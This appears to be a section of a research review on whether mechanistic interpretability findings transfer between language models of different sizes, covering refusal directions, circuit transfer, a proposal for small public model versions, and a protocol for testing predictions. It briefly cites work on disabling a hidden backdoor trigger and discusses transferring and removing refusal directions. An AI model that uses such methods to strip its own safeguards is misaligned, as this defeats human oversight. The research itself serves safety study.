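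The 102% is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than the 54%, whose map was fitted only on ordinary questions. A map fitted on harmful and harmless prompts learns to turn one model's averages for these groups into the other's. It should therefore produce something close to the second model's own refusal direction, which recovered 97% when built from the same 32 prompts.

Carrying was more useful for a direction that scores whether an answer is correct. On ARC-Challenge science questions, the carried direction recovered 88% of the benefit of the second model's own direction, without using any correct answers from that model. The best direction the researchers could build in the second model without such answers gave no benefit. They used the correctness direction only to score answers, so it is unknown whether the models themselves use it.

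### Circuits and small public models

Circuits are harder to transfer than directions because larger models have more components, and it isn't obvious which of these correspond to the smaller model's components. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) learns a matching. The researchers score the importance of each of the 528 heads and MLP blocks in a 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, and a trained matrix converts these into scores for the 700 components of the 3-billion-parameter version. They then keep the highest-scoring components, corrupt the rest and measure how much of the model's performance remains, averaged over circuits of different sizes.

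The table compares the predicted circuits with circuits found directly in the larger model. The researchers trained the matrix without the task in question. The last column is a control in which they scrambled the small model's scores.

| Task | Random matrix | Found directly | Predicted from small model | Scrambled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Multiple choice | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
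| Addition | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Subtraction | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Science questions, hard | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

On average, the predicted circuits did better than those found directly (0.44 against 0.38), partly because the direct method hardly beat a random matrix on three of the six tasks. On the three where it did work, the predicted circuits were equally good on one and worse on two. On the easy science questions, scrambled scores gave about two thirds of the improvement over a random matrix, so much of that success came from what the matrix had learned about the larger model. The tasks are also related, since addition was among the training tasks when subtraction was the test.

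Shao and colleagues report that transfer was weaker between models that differed more in size, and much weaker in the Qwen-2.5 family. Circuits therefore transfer partially at best, and the method still needs access to the larger model.

Upadhyay and colleagues, who work at the AI company Martian, want the law to require small public versions of the most capable models. A company would have three months to release a model with 0.5% to 5% of the original's parameters, trained first on the same data and then to imitate the original's outputs. They estimate that an 8-billion-parameter version would cost about $93,000. Outside researchers could use it to develop safety methods that the company then applies to the original.

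Their argument depends on the claim that such methods transfer reliably. One of the studies they cite, which shares an author with the proposal, trained a direction to disable a hidden trigger in a model with half a billion parameters. When transferred to models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, the direction cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to below 5%. Armstrong and colleagues' results strengthen the case that directions transfer, in models with up to 72 billion parameters. The case that circuits transfer is much weaker, and a small model may lack the abilities that make the large one dangerous. A small model trained to imitate a large one's outputs may also compute them differently.

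### Late layers and attention designs

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) argue that findings about how models process their input should transfer, but that findings about how they reach an answer probably won't. They compared 14 models on 800 reasoning problems using CKA, the similarity score discussed earlier, and checked one result on two larger models. They divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. Average similarity was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it.

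It is unclear what this large drop means. One figure in the paper shows a similarity of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Late layers also prepare scores for the next token, and the models have different vocabularies, so their activations could differ even if the models reached the answer in similar ways. High similarity does not show a shared mechanism either, since untrained models were more similar (0.864) than trained ones (0.612).

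The result is consistent with the transfer of directions. In their main experiments, Armstrong and colleagues took their directions from halfway or three quarters of the way through each model. In a further experiment, they transferred a separate refusal direction to every layer and removed each one at its own layer. This reduced refusals about as much as removing the second model's own directions did. That experiment included the last quarter of the layers but did not test them separately, and Usama and Chang's results are a good reason to do so.

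Usama and Chang also report that the effect of removing an attention head depends on the attention design. In ordinary multi-head attention, each head has its own keys and values, while in grouped-query attention several heads share them. Removing the most influential head changed 43% to 63% of answers in four models that they label multi-head, but 20% in two that they label grouped-query. They conclude that findings from multi-head models may not apply to grouped-query models.

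This evidence is weak. It covers six models and 30 problems per model, so 20% is six answers. Some labels also appear to be wrong. The Qwen-2.5 models, which account for two of the four high figures, use grouped-query attention, and all the heads of Gemma-1-2B share one set of keys and values. That leaves SmolLM2 as the only ordinary multi-head model of the four. We don't yet know whether attention design affects transfer. Finding out would require training models that differ only in that design.

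### What "the same mechanism" could mean

Disagreements about whether a result carries over are partly about what should match between the models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) distinguishes five kinds of correspondence between components of different models.

| Correspondence | What matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Removing it has the same effect on the same behaviour |
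| Developmental | When it appears in training | It forms after about 2 billion tokens in both models |
| Positional | Where it is | It is about halfway through the layers of both models |
| Relational | How it interacts with other components | An induction head relies on an earlier head that attends to the previous token |
| Configurational | Its geometry in the weights or activations | A linear map takes one model's refusal direction to the other's |

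A component can match in some of these ways and not in others. Trott tested two of them on heads that attend to the previous token, using Pythia models of four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with nine seeds each. These heads appeared at around step 1,000 in every size, slightly earlier in larger models. Their location was less consistent, and in the 14-million-parameter model the strongest head was in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. A claim about a particular layer may therefore be wrong even for another seed of the same model.

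The agreement in timing has limits too. Few checkpoints came from after step 1,000, so small differences in timing would be hard to see. All the models learned from the same data, which could have set the timing. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output. *Reading Without a Reader* found that heads with similar attention patterns differed in how much removing them affected copying.

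Trott regards functional correspondence as the minimum for calling two components the same, and the other kinds as additional evidence. This order makes sense for anyone who wants to predict or change behaviour. The other kinds still help researchers decide where to look in a large model.

### Predict the result, then test it

Finding a similar structure in a larger model is weak evidence if the researcher decides only afterwards what counts as similar. A stricter test has three steps.

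1. **State what should transfer.** Name the component, the behaviour, how to measure both, and the kind of correspondence. "Induction heads drive in-context learning" is too vague, because the answer depends on whether in-context learning means lower loss on later tokens or accuracy after worked examples.
2. **Predict the result in the larger model.** Give a number, and say what result would count as failure. If possible, include the prediction of a rival explanation.
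3. **Run the experiment there.** Use the same intervention, with random components of the same number and from the same layers as a control. Include the kinds of input to which the claim is supposed to apply.

Suppose a small model answers 40% of prompts correctly. Removing the top 2% of its heads, ranked by some score, lowers this to 16%, while removing the same number of random heads lowers it to 36%. The 20-point difference is half of the original accuracy. If the mechanism transfers at full strength, a larger model that scores 70% should lose about 35 points more from removing the chosen heads than from removing random ones. The researcher might decide in advance that a difference below 10 points counts as failure. If accuracy then falls to 62% without the chosen heads and 66% without the random ones, the difference is 4 points and the claim that the mechanism transfers has failed, even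 if the chosen heads have the predicted attention pattern.

Removing several different percentages of heads, as Yin and Steinhardt did, shows whether the conclusion depends on how many are removed. The top 2% is about three heads in Pythia-160M but about 20 in Pythia-6.9B, so removing a fixed number would be a much smaller intervention in the larger model. A fixed percentage might include heads that do something else. If removing one head changes nothing, the researcher should also remove groups, because other heads may compensate.

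Testing several sizes is better than testing two because it can show a trend. In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model, the two kinds of head were about equally important for learning from examples, but the gap between them grew with model size up to 7 billion parameters. A researcher who studied only the smallest model could have missed the difference. A trend like this can support a forecast for a model too large to study, but the forecast is less reliable if that model also has a different architecture or training recipe.

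With a closed model, outsiders can usually only develop a claim and make a precise prediction, because testing the prediction on the original model requires access to its weights or activations. A small public version would help with the first two steps, but the company would still have to run the test.
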